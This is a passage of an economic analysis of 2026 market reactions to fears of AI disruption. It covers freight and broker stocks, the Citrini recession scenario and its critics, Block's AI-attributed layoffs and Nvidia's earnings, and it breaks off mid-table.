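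DW reported that the property firms' values were largely stagnant in the month after the fall. But AI also brings these companies work. In May, *How the multibillion dollar AI data center boom has transformed CBRE* (Goldman, 2026) described how much building data centers had changed the company. If AI empties offices, CBRE will lose leasing fees, but it may earn some of that money back from data centers.

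### The karaoke company

Investors had regarded transport as fairly safe from AI. On Thursday 12 February, Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers was writing a note that made this point, arguing that an AI bot can't move goods. Before he had finished, transport shares were down about 6%, and he had to add that AI might hurt logistics companies after all (Sosnick (2026), *An AI Minefield*).

The trigger was a press release from Algorhythm Holdings, which sold karaoke machines as The Singing Machine Company until it turned to freight in 2024. Algorhythm said its SemiCab software let customers handle 300% to 400% more freight without hiring. The company also said the software cut the miles trucks drive empty by 70%, according to Dezember and Berger (2026), in *Meet the Former Karaoke Company That Sank Trucking Stocks*.

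Algorhythm had a market value of $6 million. The freight companies lost $17.4 billion, about 2,900 times as much. In the quarter to September, Algorhythm had sales of less than $2 million and lost nearly $3 million. SemiCab was handling thousands of loads a month in India and had only begun to sign up American customers. C.H. Robinson manages more than 100,000 shipments a day, or about three million a month, so 10,000 loads a month would be 0.3% of its volume. Gary Atkinson, Algorhythm's chief executive, said he had never imagined such a day. The following Tuesday he was stressing collaboration with the industry, Bakshi reported.

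C.H. Robinson's shares fell by as much as 24% on Thursday before closing 14.5% lower. They were up 1.5% early on Friday, according to *How a Former Karaoke Company Slammed Freight Stocks* (Root, 2026), but needed a 17% rise to recover the loss.

C.H. Robinson has done well since. It reported market share gains for the second quarter (Ohlemeier (2026), *C.H. Robinson Extends Multi-Year Outperformance in Q2 2026*) and a higher profit of $198.5 million for the third (dpa-AFX's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide Inc. Reveals Advance In Q3 Income* (2026)). Its own AI was still raising productivity in the autumn, according to The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson reports air freight profit growth* (2026).

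The share price has not followed. A fund's filing implies a price of about $148 at the end of September (Rich, 2026, *C.H. Robinson Worldwide, Inc. $CHRW Shares Bought by Avidian Wealth Enterprises LLC*), 26% below the record close of $200.59 on 6 February. That record may have been too high, since the shares had gained 21.3% in January despite mixed results (iTiger, *This trucking company is AI's latest casualty*).

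### Information or contagion

The launches contained very little news. Insurify's app was almost a week old, Hazel's new feature resembled older products, the property brokers fell without any launch, and nobody had checked Algorhythm's claims on a large American customer. On Thursday investors also sold drug distributors, and the Swiss freight company Kuehne + Nagel fell 13%. David Sekera of Morningstar said some investors had a "sell first, ask questions later" mentality and were trying to guess which industry others would sell next. Such an investor can lose money by waiting to find out whether a threat is real.

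Momentum traders, who buy shares that are rising and sell those that are falling, probably made the moves larger. Sosnick thought they had overreacted to bad news about AI just as they had overreacted to good news for three years. David Lefkowitz of UBS Global Wealth Management told MarketWatch that not much had changed in the businesses themselves. MSCI's *Markets in Focus* (2026) found similar signs in software. Investors had marked down the whole industry with little distinction between companies, while analysts' short-term profit forecasts rose throughout February. Investors who had learned something specific about AI should have treated a company with its own data differently from one without.

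Bespoke Investment Group concluded that the fear was mostly sentiment because C.H. Robinson's bonds barely moved on Thursday, and the largest issue rose. The bond prices are good evidence that investors didn't expect the company to go bankrupt. But slower profit growth hurts shareholders without reducing the fixed payments that bondholders receive. By the formula used earlier for software companies, cutting expected long-term growth from 4% to 3% lowers the value of a share by 14%, almost exactly as much as C.H. Robinson's shares fell. Investors could have made that modest revision without having any reason to sell the bonds.

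Investors were also more selective than the karaoke story suggests. An index of American trucking shares fell 6.6%, while RXO, Landstar and C.H. Robinson, which mainly arrange transport on other companies' trucks, fell two to three times as much. Investors would have good reason to worry about those companies if AI can match loads with trucks. Insurance, wealth and property firms also earn much of their income by advising clients or bringing two sides together, and they employ many office staff to do it. According to BIS (2026), swings in individual shares grew much more than swings in the indexes over the winter, as American investors moved into banks, energy and industrial companies. This pattern differs from a general panic, in which shares would have fallen together.

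Ariel Rosa of Citigroup doubted that Algorhythm would disrupt the freight industry but thought it quite probable that somebody eventually would. Giorgos Zacharia, who co-founded Insurify, said investors may have overreacted to his app, but that many other brokers would build their own versions. Both comments are consistent with investors treating a minor product as a reminder of a serious risk. Most analysts quoted that week considered the selling overdone, but analysts recommend buying more than half of the companies in the S&P 500, so their opinion is weak evidence. The launches explain the timing of the falls, and investors picked these industries because of the nature of their businesses, but nothing published that week could justify the size of the falls, such as 8% rather than 2% or 20%.

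### Research on AI exposure and share prices

Studies of larger groups of companies show that investors have not always treated exposure to AI as bad news. In *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of each company's work generative AI could affect. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a portfolio of the most exposed companies outperformed one of the least exposed by 0.44% a day. Investors apparently expected AI to cut the most exposed companies' costs and those companies to keep the savings.

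In February 2026 investors lowered their valuations of companies with the same kind of exposure. This makes sense if they had begun to expect competitors to pass the savings on to customers, as in the adviser example. On 20 February, Bank of America's European strategists warned that markets could no longer price AI as "upside-only" (Fortune, 2026). Deutsche Bank likewise saw the selling as a correction of perhaps overly optimistic expectations (Pringle, 2026).

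A much larger study covers the period of the scare trade itself. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used records of 380 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. The records run from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers worked in three steps:

1. They combined the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one measure of how fast AI use was growing.
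2. They estimated how closely each company's share price moved with that measure, and called this its AI exposure.
3. They sorted companies into five groups by exposure and compared the groups' later returns.

The most exposed fifth of companies beat the least exposed by 0.60 percentage points a week, or about 31 points a year before compounding. The gap was still 0.35 points after the researchers allowed for the rise in chip shares, so Nvidia's success did not fully explain it. In the five days around a release by a leading AI developer, the most exposed companies did better by 1.7%. More than half of the weekly gap remained when the researchers removed the weeks with such releases, so investors were repricing companies steadily and not only around launches.

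The same study gives some support to the view that investors were too hard on brokers and advisers. Brokers' work depends on persuasion and negotiation, and occupations that rely on communication and persuasion tended to be in companies whose shares rose with AI use, while analytical occupations tended to be in companies whose shares did not. However, these are averages across the whole economy and are weak evidence about any one industry. The sample also covers a short period and about 2% of the world's AI use, and it probably contains too many software developers.

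*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined which kinds of company investors punished, using 31 firms and three dates between late January and early March. Around 24 February, companies that sell services for old computer systems did about 2.6 percentage points worse over three days than other firms with the same exposure to such systems. This is at most suggestive evidence that investors could tell business models apart, because the sample is small and the result has only borderline statistical significance.

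### Whether both fears can be true

By mid-February investors were selling shares in the hyperscalers because AI might earn too little, and shares in brokers because AI might be good enough to threaten their business. "Those two things can't be true at the same time," Julia Wang, an investment chief at Nomura's wealth management business, told Bloomberg, as Wittenstein and Vlastelica reported.

Her reasoning has some force, because AI can only ruin brokers if customers use a great deal of it, and heavy use should bring revenue to data center owners. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) sets out a theory that leads to a similar conclusion. People who fear that AI will take their income can buy shares in AI companies as partial insurance, which raises the price of those shares. On that theory, growing fear of disruption should have helped Microsoft and Amazon, yet their shares fell too.

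Both fears could come true, because AI could be very widely used and still not earn back what its builders spent. Only the extreme versions contradict each other, since a technology that nobody uses cannot destroy an industry.

Customers might keep most of the gains from AI. Suppose they pay brokers $100 million a year for a service, and new competitors offer the same service for $30 million, of which they spend $10 million on computing. If all the customers switch, the brokers lose $100 million of revenue, the customers save $70 million and the data center owners receive $10 million. If those owners need $15 million a year to earn back their investment, they lose as well as the brokers, and both fears turn out to be right.

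Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need to be worth the $852 billion and $965 billion at which investors valued them in the spring. Ten years on, they would need a combined $2.79 trillion a year if investors want a 15% return and a quarter of revenue becomes free cash flow, or $733 billion if investors want a 10% return and 40% of revenue becomes free cash flow. If the world then spent $5 trillion a year on AI software and services, a figure Peterson chose for illustration, the two companies would have to capture between 15% and 56% of it. An AI industry of that size would surely disrupt many businesses, but it could still disappoint the two companies' shareholders.

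Competition could also make AI very cheap. Peterson cites figures from the cloud platform Vercel, where use of OpenAI's models nearly doubled between June and July 2026 but the value of that use at published prices rose only about 15%. The average price of a token fell by around 40%, perhaps partly because customers chose cheaper models. After the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, shares in its rivals Zhipu and MiniMax fell 35.1% and 17.1%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop AI but have other large businesses, did not fall significantly. A cheap model like this is bad for other developers, and it is also bad for brokers because more of their competitors can afford to use it. The hyperscalers have escaped this problem so far, judging by the growth and margins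 of their cloud businesses in autumn 2026.

The two losses might also come years apart. A hyperscaler generally expects to write off a server within six years. If a company's profits grow 4% a year and the discount rate is 10%, about 71% of the value of its shares comes from profits after the sixth year. If AI begins to take a broker's customers in 2033, the broker's shares should fall as soon as investors expect it, but the servers bought in 2026 will have worn out before earning anything from those customers.

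Something similar happened with the internet, which still made travel agents, classified advertising and video rental shops largely redundant after the telecoms bust of the early 2000s, as Bloomberg's *AI’s Threat to Entire Firms Is Driving the New Scare Trade* (2026) noted in March. An investor would have been right to sell both the fibre companies and Blockbuster in 2000.

Investors had another reason in February 2026 to doubt that the hyperscalers' shareholders would receive the gains. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private, and *Hedging the Singularity* notes that founders and early investors own much of AI. The cloud companies do take a share of the developers' income, which weakens this argument. According to Peterson, Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through cloud marketplaces, which kept about 16% of that money in fees, and it also pays cloud companies for computing.

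Share prices depend on how likely investors think each outcome is, so two outcomes that can't both happen can still lower prices at the same time. Suppose a hyperscaler would lose 40% of its value if AI disappointed, and a broker would lose 50% if AI did unexpectedly well. If investors raise their estimate of each outcome's probability from 10% to 30%, the hyperscaler's shares should fall by about 8% and the broker's by about 11%. Investors in February may have become less sure that AI would turn out moderately well for everyone.

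Wang's objection does limit how strongly anyone can hold both fears at once. An investor who expected AI to take over most of the brokers' work by 2028 had little reason to expect idle data centers that year.

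## The Citrini essay and the fear of an AI recession

Until late February, investors had mostly applied their fear of AI disruption to one industry at a time. On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research (2026) extended it to the whole American economy in an essay, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Alap Shah, the investment chief of Lotus Technology Management, contributed the idea for the essay and co-wrote it. James van Geelen founded Citrini in 2023, and the firm gained a large following by identifying AI and weight-loss drugs early as investments (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral doomsday AI essay*).

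The essay is written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI has exceeded every expectation and data center builders have prospered, but the economy is in a deep recession.

### From office jobs to mortgages

The events unfold in this order:

1. In mid-2026, AI agents can copy an ordinary business program within weeks. A large company threatens to build its own and gets a 30% discount from its software supplier.
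2. Companies lay off office workers and spend much of the savings on more AI. The software firm ServiceNow cuts 15% of its staff in October 2026. Its customers have been cutting jobs too, and they cancel the licences of the people who leave.
3. In early 2027, personal AI agents compare every price and avoid every fee. Card companies, delivery apps, estate agents and insurers lose income.
4. Households spend less. A product manager who earned $180,000 now drives for Uber for $45,000, and people who still have office jobs save in case they are next. A recession begins in the second quarter of 2027.
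5. Loans to software companies go bad, starting in the third quarter of 2027. Life insurers hold many of them, and share prices crash in November.
6. By June 2028 house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year, and lenders doubt whether even their safest borrowers can keep paying their mortgages. Unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak of October 2026.

Citrini describes a loop with "no natural brake", in which companies use the savings from each round of layoffs to pay for the AI that makes the next round possible. It uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches households as income.

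All six steps are a thought experiment. Citrini calls them "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface, and Newsquawk (2026) told traders that they were not the firm's base case. Citrini makes forecasts only in the closing lines. It is certain that AI will keep improving at a growing pace and that some of the scenario's other events won't happen, and it expects employers to pay a smaller premium for human intelligence. Readers could easily miss that the steps are hypothetical, since invented headlines credited to Bloomberg and the Financial Times appear alongside real facts, such as the $5 billion loan behind the 2022 buyout of the software firm Zendesk.

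Two days later Shah was calling for a tax on AI gains and describing a case in which employers cut 5% of white-collar workers within 18 months, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026). By the essay's figures, white-collar workers hold half of all jobs. If none of those 5% found new work, unemployment would rise from the 4.3% of early 2026 to about 6.7%. It would reach 10.2% only if about 12% of white-collar workers were out of work.

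One of the essay's key numbers looks too high. Citrini writes that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending (spending on non-essentials) by 3% to 4%, but it attributes only 75% of that spending to white-collar workers. If 2% of them stopped spending altogether, the fall would be 1.5%. The rest of the predicted fall would have to come from layoffs among the very highest earners, or from cutbacks by frightened people who still have their jobs.

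### The fall of 23 February

On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 1.7%, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). The Oracle and Palantir figures below come from Trading Economics' *US Stocks Decline on Week Start* (2026), and the others come from *Stock Market Update*.

| | Main business | 23 February | Named in the essay |
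|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | computers and consulting | −13% | no |
| KKR | private equity and credit | −8.9% | yes |
| Capital One | credit cards | −8.8% | yes |
| American Express | credit cards | −7.2% | yes |
| Ares | private credit | −7.0% | no |
| Oracle and Palantir | software | −4% | no |
| Blue Owl | private credit | −3.4% | yes |

In the essay, Capital One's shares fall more than 10% over several weeks in the spring of 2027, but its actual shares fell almost that much in one day.

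In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* (Smith, 2026), the economist Noah Smith doubted that investors had learned anything and suggested that traders had sold shares in the companies the essay named out of fear. His example was DoorDash, which also fell. He argued that programmers could always have copied its app, and that its real protection is its existing network of restaurants and customers. Smith is probably right about DoorDash, but Ares lost about as much as American Express without appearing in the essay, so investors were also selling shares based on the type of business.

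There was a lot of other news. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs on Friday, and by Saturday he had announced temporary tariffs of 15%. IBM's shares fell because of Anthropic's post about COBOL. A snowstorm cancelled thousands of flights, and United Airlines' shares fell 5.2%, according to PBS.

Investors knew about both the essay and the tariffs before trading began. Sosnick (2026) wrote that day that the S&P 500 still opened almost flat and briefly rose before software and then financial shares pulled it down. This fits fear spreading from trader to trader better than it fits a sober assessment of new information.

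The Dow gives a rough idea of how much the essay can explain. It weights companies by share price, so each dollar off a member's shares takes about six points off the index. IBM's fall of $33.78 accounts for about 200 of the 822 points the Dow lost, and American Express, which the essay describes as the card company hit hardest, accounts for another 150. According to Fortune (2026), the Wall Street Journal called the essay one of the factors behind the drop, while the Financial Times thought the market was expensive and investors were looking for an excuse to sell. On Tuesday the Dow regained 383 points. IBM rose 2.7%, but American Express fell another 0.3%.

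### How fast companies could replace people

Citadel Securities (2026), one of the largest American trading firms, published a reply that week. Its strategist Frank Flight argued that Citrini had confused how quickly AI improves with how quickly companies adopt it. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. If AI were about to replace workers, Flight wrote, daily use of AI at work should be rising sharply, but a survey tracked by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis showed it was fairly stable.

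The survey is good evidence about February 2026 but weaker evidence about 2028, because growth in a new technology looks slow just before it speeds up. Agents also make the number of daily users a poorer guide, since one employee can run many of them.

Flight also expected computing to become more expensive as companies automated more, until people were cheaper for some tasks. However, the essay compares a manager earning $180,000 a year with an agent costing $200 a month, so the agent's price could rise 75-fold before the manager was cheaper. The $200 is unrealistically low for a full-time replacement, but a shortage of data centers would probably slow automation long before the price did.

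The Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports a poll of finance experts on whether an AI productivity boom within five years would substantially reduce the stock market value of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, the answers were 10% agree, 29% disagree and 61% uncertain. The economist Anil Kashyap, who took part, thought Citrini had large organisations reacting "way, way more quickly than is plausible". Nobody asked the panel about a recession, so the poll bears more on the February share prices than on the rest of Citrini's scenario.

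### Who buys the output

Neil Shearing replied in Capital Economics' *On that AI "doom loop"* that Citrini had treated losses to particular industries as losses to the economy. In Citrini's essay, AI agents cut the commission for a home buyer's estate agent from at least 2.5% to under 1%. On a $500,000 house, the estate agent loses at least $7,500, and the buyer or seller has that much more to spend on other things. Brian Albrecht similarly objected in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that Citrini never asks what happens to prices, or to demand once intelligence becomes much cheaper.

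Citadel Securities also pointed out that GDP equals consumption plus investment, government spending and net exports, so if output rises while households buy less, at least one of the other three must rise.

This is a strong objection to Ghost GDP as a lasting condition, but a weaker one to the recession, because the essay has real GDP falling in 2027. Consumption is about 70% of American GDP, so other spending would have to rise by 2.1% of GDP to offset a 3% drop in consumption. Citadel Securities put AI capital expenditure at $650 billion, or 2% of GDP. That spending would have to double to fill the gap, and by more than that if some of it went on imported chips, which add nothing to American output.

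In the Citrini essay, the hyperscalers' spending on building barely grows, staying at $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter, while companies in general spend several times as much on AI as before. The hyperscalers' actual quarterly spending had already passed $210 billion by the September quarter of 2026. The essay's economy is short of demand partly because Citrini assumed so little building.

### Following the lost wages

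The essay's central claim can be tested using its example of a company that cuts spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Of the $30 million the staff lose, AI suppliers receive $15 million and the company keeps $15 million as profit. No income has disappeared, so total spending falls only if the suppliers and the company spend less of the $30 million than the staff did.

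Suppose the staff spent 90% of their pay, and let r be the share of lost pay they recover from new jobs or from benefits that the government borrows to provide. Let s be the share of the $30 million that its new owners spend or invest. Demand then falls if

s < 0.9 × (1 − r).

| Lost pay that staff recover | Spending they cut | Share others must spend or invest |
|---|---|---|
| none | $27.0 million | 90% |
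| 25%, like the product manager | $20.3 million | 68% |
| 50% | $13.5 million | 45% |
| 75% | $6.8 million | 23% |

In 2026 the hyperscalers were spending about 90% of their operating cash on capital expenditure. If AI suppliers spend 90% of their $15 million and shareholders spend 30% of theirs, s is 60%, and demand does not fall as long as the laid-off staff recover at least a third of their pay. If the suppliers invested only 40%, the hyperscalers' average over the previous ten years, s would drop to 35% and the staff would need to recover about 61% of their pay.

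If competition forces the company to pass its $15 million on to customers as lower prices, demand holds up even if the staff recover nothing. This assumes that customers spend 90% of what they save and that AI suppliers also keep spending 90%.

Demand is therefore most likely to fall if people stay out of work for a long time, companies keep the savings as profit, and data center owners stop building. Shearing accepted a version of this, in which a few technology firms make excess profits and save them. He expected governments to tax those profits and spend the money, noting that they had acted on a large scale in the pandemic. The Citrini essay had already argued that American taxes fall mostly on people's pay, so revenue would shrink just as the need for spending grew. But a government that can borrow in its own currency can spend before the revenue arrives, so any delay would more likely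 come from politics.

The example leaves out changes in wealth. The top 10% of earners do more than half of American consumer spending, according to the essay, and they also own most of the shares. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute judged that stock market gains had so far supported spending more than AI investment had, and were even more fragile. A fall in AI shares could therefore reduce consumption before AI replaced any workers.

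Aberdeen Investments treats job losses from AI and a collapse in AI spending as separate dangers. It added a scenario called "AI eats all the jobs", borrowing from the Citrini essay but trying to make the economics more coherent. In another scenario, AI spending collapses, unemployment rises by two percentage points and GDP falls 1.5% over three quarters. Aberdeen gave this more ordinary recession a 15% probability.

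### Why companies might do it anyway

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models why companies would lay off workers even if they could foresee that layoffs would hurt demand. In the model, each company in an industry gets the whole saving from replacing a worker but shares the loss of customers with its competitors.

If a worker costs $100,000 and an AI system can do the job for $30,000, replacing the worker saves $70,000. With the values the paper uses for illustration, the worker recovers 30% of the lost pay and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35,000 of sales. If ten companies share the market, each loses $3,500, so a company will replace the worker as long as fitting AI into the job costs less than $66,500. The ten companies together gain only if it costs less than $35,000. Any replacement that costs between those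 two amounts lowers the industry's total profits. Companies that know this will still replace workers, because a company that holds back loses sales anyway when its rivals do so.

In the model, a tax on each replaced worker solves the problem if it equals the sales that rivals lose, here $31,500. A tax on profits does not solve it because it leaves a firm's choice between worker and machine unchanged. Shah's proposed tax on AI gains could pay for benefits, but by this reasoning it would not slow the layoffs.

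The model partly supports Citrini's remark that each company's response was rational and the collective result catastrophic. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits in the industry, and much of the lost demand follows from that assumption. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas later relax the assumption and still find too much automation. But the model covers only one industry, and money that leaves it may be spent in another.

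*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models the whole economy and is meant as a stress test, not a forecast. In the model, labor's share of income falls as AI replaces workers and as weak demand pushes companies to automate more, and it rises as new kinds of work appear. The share holds steady, settles at a lower level or collapses, depending on how fast these changes happen. Chen gives a threshold for the collapse, but the short proof in the main text has a sign problem, because its formula implies that faster replacement makes the economy more stable. The paper is useful for listing what to measure, but much less useful for judging how close a collapse is.

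Wages can rise even when labor's share of output falls. If output grows from $100 to $120 while labor's share drops from 60% to 52%, total wages still rise from $60 to $62.40. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimated that the falling share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation should raise wages in all 12 industrialized countries they studied. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) similarly finds that, in its model, wages fall only if AI can replace labor more easily than existing estimates suggest.

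These results cover long periods, but Citrini's case depends on rapid change. By the essay's figures, labor's share of GDP fell by eight percentage points in the 50 years to 2024, then falls by another ten in about four years, roughly 15 times as fast. There is also a precedent for a long wait before wages rise. In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named the "Engels pause". Lichtenberg reports that Allen thinks the United States and Britain have been in another such pause since the early 1970s.

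### Block cuts nearly half its staff

On the evening of 26 February, hours after Nvidia's fall, the payments company Block announced layoffs that looked like the second step described in the essay. Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* described a cut from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, wrote that a much smaller team using AI tools "can do more and do it better". He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year.

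Block's shares rose about 26% in after-hours trading, from $54.53 to nearly $69, according to Fortune (2026). The first layoffs in the essay also raise profits and share prices.

Critics accused Block of "AI-washing", or presenting ordinary cost-cutting as progress in AI. Small (2026) reported in *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People, Blaming ‘AI Innovation.’ Critics Blame ‘AI-Washing.’* that the company had grown from 3,835 employees in 2019 to 12,430 in 2022, and that its shares had lost 40% since early 2025. Even with 6,000 people, Block would be more than 50% larger than in 2019. The Decoder added that Block had duplicate teams and had capped its headcount before any push into AI.

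According to Gizmodo, Dorsey told Wired that AI tools became much better in December at working on large existing programs. This is plausible for programming, but it left Block less than three months to find out whether AI could do the work of 4,000 people, many of whom were not programmers. Dorsey also called the cuts proactive, which suggests that he was acting on what he expected AI to do.

Block has prospered since. In August Dorsey said it was developing products faster than before (Adams, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, 2026). Gross profit for the September quarter rose 22% to $3.23 billion, and adjusted operating income rose 92% to $923 million (24/7 Wall St., *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026*, 2026). On 4 November the shares rose 15.3% to close at $87.63 (SmartArena, *Block*, 2026), 61% above their price before the layoffs.

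Those results are weaker evidence for Dorsey's explanation than they look. Gross profit was about $580 million higher than a year earlier and operating income about $440 million higher, so operating expenses rose by roughly $140 million despite the layoffs. Most of the growth came from lending to users of Cash App, Block's payment app, and loan losses were rising. Block has shown that it can run and grow with far fewer people, but one would expect that whether AI had replaced them or Block had employed too many.

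### Jobs and productivity in February 2026

American unemployment was 4.28% when Citadel Securities wrote its reply. Advertisements for software engineers on the job site Indeed were up 11% in a year, applications to start new businesses were growing quickly, and data center construction was adding jobs. None of this looked like the start of a white-collar collapse. The rise in software advertisements is less impressive than it sounds, though, because they had dropped steeply after 2022 and not every advertisement leads to a hire.

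AI may reduce hiring before it causes layoffs. Chen notes that a hiring freeze is harder to see than a layoff because nobody loses a job. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite early evidence that AI was hurting entry-level workers in particular. It comes from a 2025 study by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues, who used payroll records from ADP, a company that processes pay for millions of Americans. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work, after allowing for changes that affected whole companies. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs.

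Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and could rule out average effects of more than 2%. The two results can both be right, because an employer that stops hiring beginners leaves the pay of its existing staff unchanged, so an average over all workers may not show the loss of jobs for beginners. But many of the exposed American jobs are in technology, which had hired too many people in the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. No comparison between occupations can fully separate those causes from AI.

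The layoffs that companies blamed on AI were few relative to total employment. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a count of over 100,000 technology workers laid off in 2025, with AI named as a main cause in more than half the cases. All 100,000 would be about 0.06% of American jobs. Block's case also gives reason to doubt companies' stated reasons for layoffs.

Chen cites experiments in which AI made people 14% to 56% faster at particular tasks, and a field study in which it slowed experienced programmers down. That study used tools from early 2025, and programming agents have improved greatly since. But speeding up one task produces a much smaller gain for the whole company. Somebody who becomes 30% faster at work that fills a fifth of the week saves less than 5% of their time. Output per hour at American companies had only begun to strengthen by November 2025, according to Haver Analytics'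 *Charts of the Week* (2025).

More worryingly, Bank of America's research institute found in February that recent productivity gains had mostly gone into profits, while labor income fell as a share of GDP. That decline began decades before AI agents, so the finding doesn't show that AI caused it, but it makes Citrini's assumption that companies would keep the savings more believable.

Central bankers were cautious about AI's effect on jobs. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in September 2025 that AI might be part of the reason young graduates were struggling to find work, but that hiring had slowed more generally. *Jack Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (Constantz and Mason, 2026) cited the European Central Bank and Goldman Sachs, which distinguished effects on certain sectors from widespread job losses.

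### The scenario against events since February

Later data are harder to interpret because of the war in the Middle East. According to the BIS, strong AI investment had helped to support the economy until late February, when the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off supplies of energy and raw materials. A weak month for jobs after that could be due to oil prices as easily as to AI.

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September, which it would probably not have done if it had seen prices and employment starting to spiral downward. In November, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) attributed part of Block's growth to steady consumer spending. Salesforce's customers had not cancelled seats in large numbers by the autumn, which is hard to reconcile with Dorsey's prediction that most companies would follow Block. Only about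 a quarter of American businesses were using AI.

Economists nevertheless became more worried during the year. In July Brynjolfsson and others organised a statement called "We Must Act Now", which more than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the number soon approached 2,000. The signers wrote that AI could bring large-scale job displacement as well as major gains in living standards, according to Fortune (2026), but they made no predictions. Michael Spence, one of the laureates, stressed how uncertain the size and timing of the effects were. Tyler Cowen, who had sided with Citrini's critics in February, also signed. The two positions are compatible, since AI could put many people out of work without causing a collapse in demand.

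The essay has been more accurate about technology than about the economy. Claude's rewrite of the programming tool Bun was at least as impressive as what Citrini imagined agents doing in 2026. But the essay's recession does not begin until the second quarter of 2027, and people who lose well-paid jobs in it live on their savings for two or three quarters before they cut back. Steady spending in the autumn of 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against the essay's economic scenario.

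## Nvidia's record results and share price fall in autumn 2026

Nvidia's results of 17 November 2026 repeated February's pattern on a larger scale. Revenue had doubled in a year and beaten forecasts. The shares rose in after-hours trading but fell the next day, and by 20 November they had lost almost half their value in just over six weeks. Reporters again pointed to doubts about AI spending, but by then Nvidia had also lost its chief executive, and the securities regulator was examining its accounts.

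### Four sets of results

The revenue and guidance figures below come from Nvidia (2026) and the company's other quarterly releases, except November's guidance, which comes from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026). The share price moves after February come from trade.var.gg's *NVDA FY2027-Q1 earnings* (2026), Xinhua's *U.S. stocks climb after strong Nvidia earnings* (2026) and Choe's *S&P 500 losing streak hits five days* (2026).

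| Results published | Revenue | Growth in a year | Guidance for next quarter | Shares the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | $68.1 billion | 73% | $78 billion | −5.5% |
| 20 May | $81.6 billion | 85% | $91 billion | −1.8% |
| 26 August | $96.2 billion | 106% | $108 billion | +8.7% |
| 17 November | $115.8 billion | 103% | $130 billion | −2.9% |

In the three quarters after February, Nvidia's revenue exceeded the midpoint of its guidance by 4.6%, 5.7% and 7.2%. If the company only meets its guidance for the quarter to January, its fiscal 2027 revenue will be about $424 billion. In February, according to Roy's figures, analysts expected $332 billion for that year and did not expect $425 billion until fiscal 2028. Investors who sold in February because they thought growth would fade within months were wrong, because the hyperscalers raised their budgets during 2026.

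The November guidance suggests slower growth. The January quarter has 14 weeks, so the guidance of $130 billion is about $9.3 billion a week, 4% more than the $8.9 billion a week in the October quarter. Revenue had grown by 18% to 20% in each of the three quarters before. If Nvidia beats its guidance by 7% again, weekly revenue will rise 12%, which is still a slowdown. Xinhua put the consensus estimate at roughly $125 billion, so the guidance beat it by 4%, compared with 7.4% in February. Nvidia also widened its forecast range from 2% to 3% either way.

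The small fall in May is hard to link to any news. trade.var.gg attributed it partly to Nvidia assuming it would sell no data center computing chips to China, but Nvidia had assumed the same in February. The rise in August is easier to explain, because Nvidia forecast strong demand into the following year, and John Belton of Gabelli had said in February that investors wanted to hear this. The rise supports the view that some investors sold in February because nobody could tell them much about 2027.

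The later results also weaken the complaint that Nvidia was spending cash it should have returned to shareholders. The shares still rose 8.7% on the day in August when media reported that it was paying $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion through buybacks and dividends in the October quarter, compared with about $4 billion in the quarter it reported in February, yet its shares fell far more in the autumn than they had in February.

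### From the October record to Huang's resignation

Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 both set records on 6 October. On 1 December Nvidia was still about 34% below its record, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026), an AP report. The 1 December price in the table comes from EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Ends at $154.57 With Volume at 0.21 Times Five-Day Average* (2026). The other prices are estimates based on reported percentage moves and the $2.6 trillion of market value Nvidia had lost by 20 November, so they could be off by a few dollars.

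| Close of trading | Share price | Below the record | News since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | about $236 | | |
| 6 November | about $191 | 19% | hyperscalers' results |
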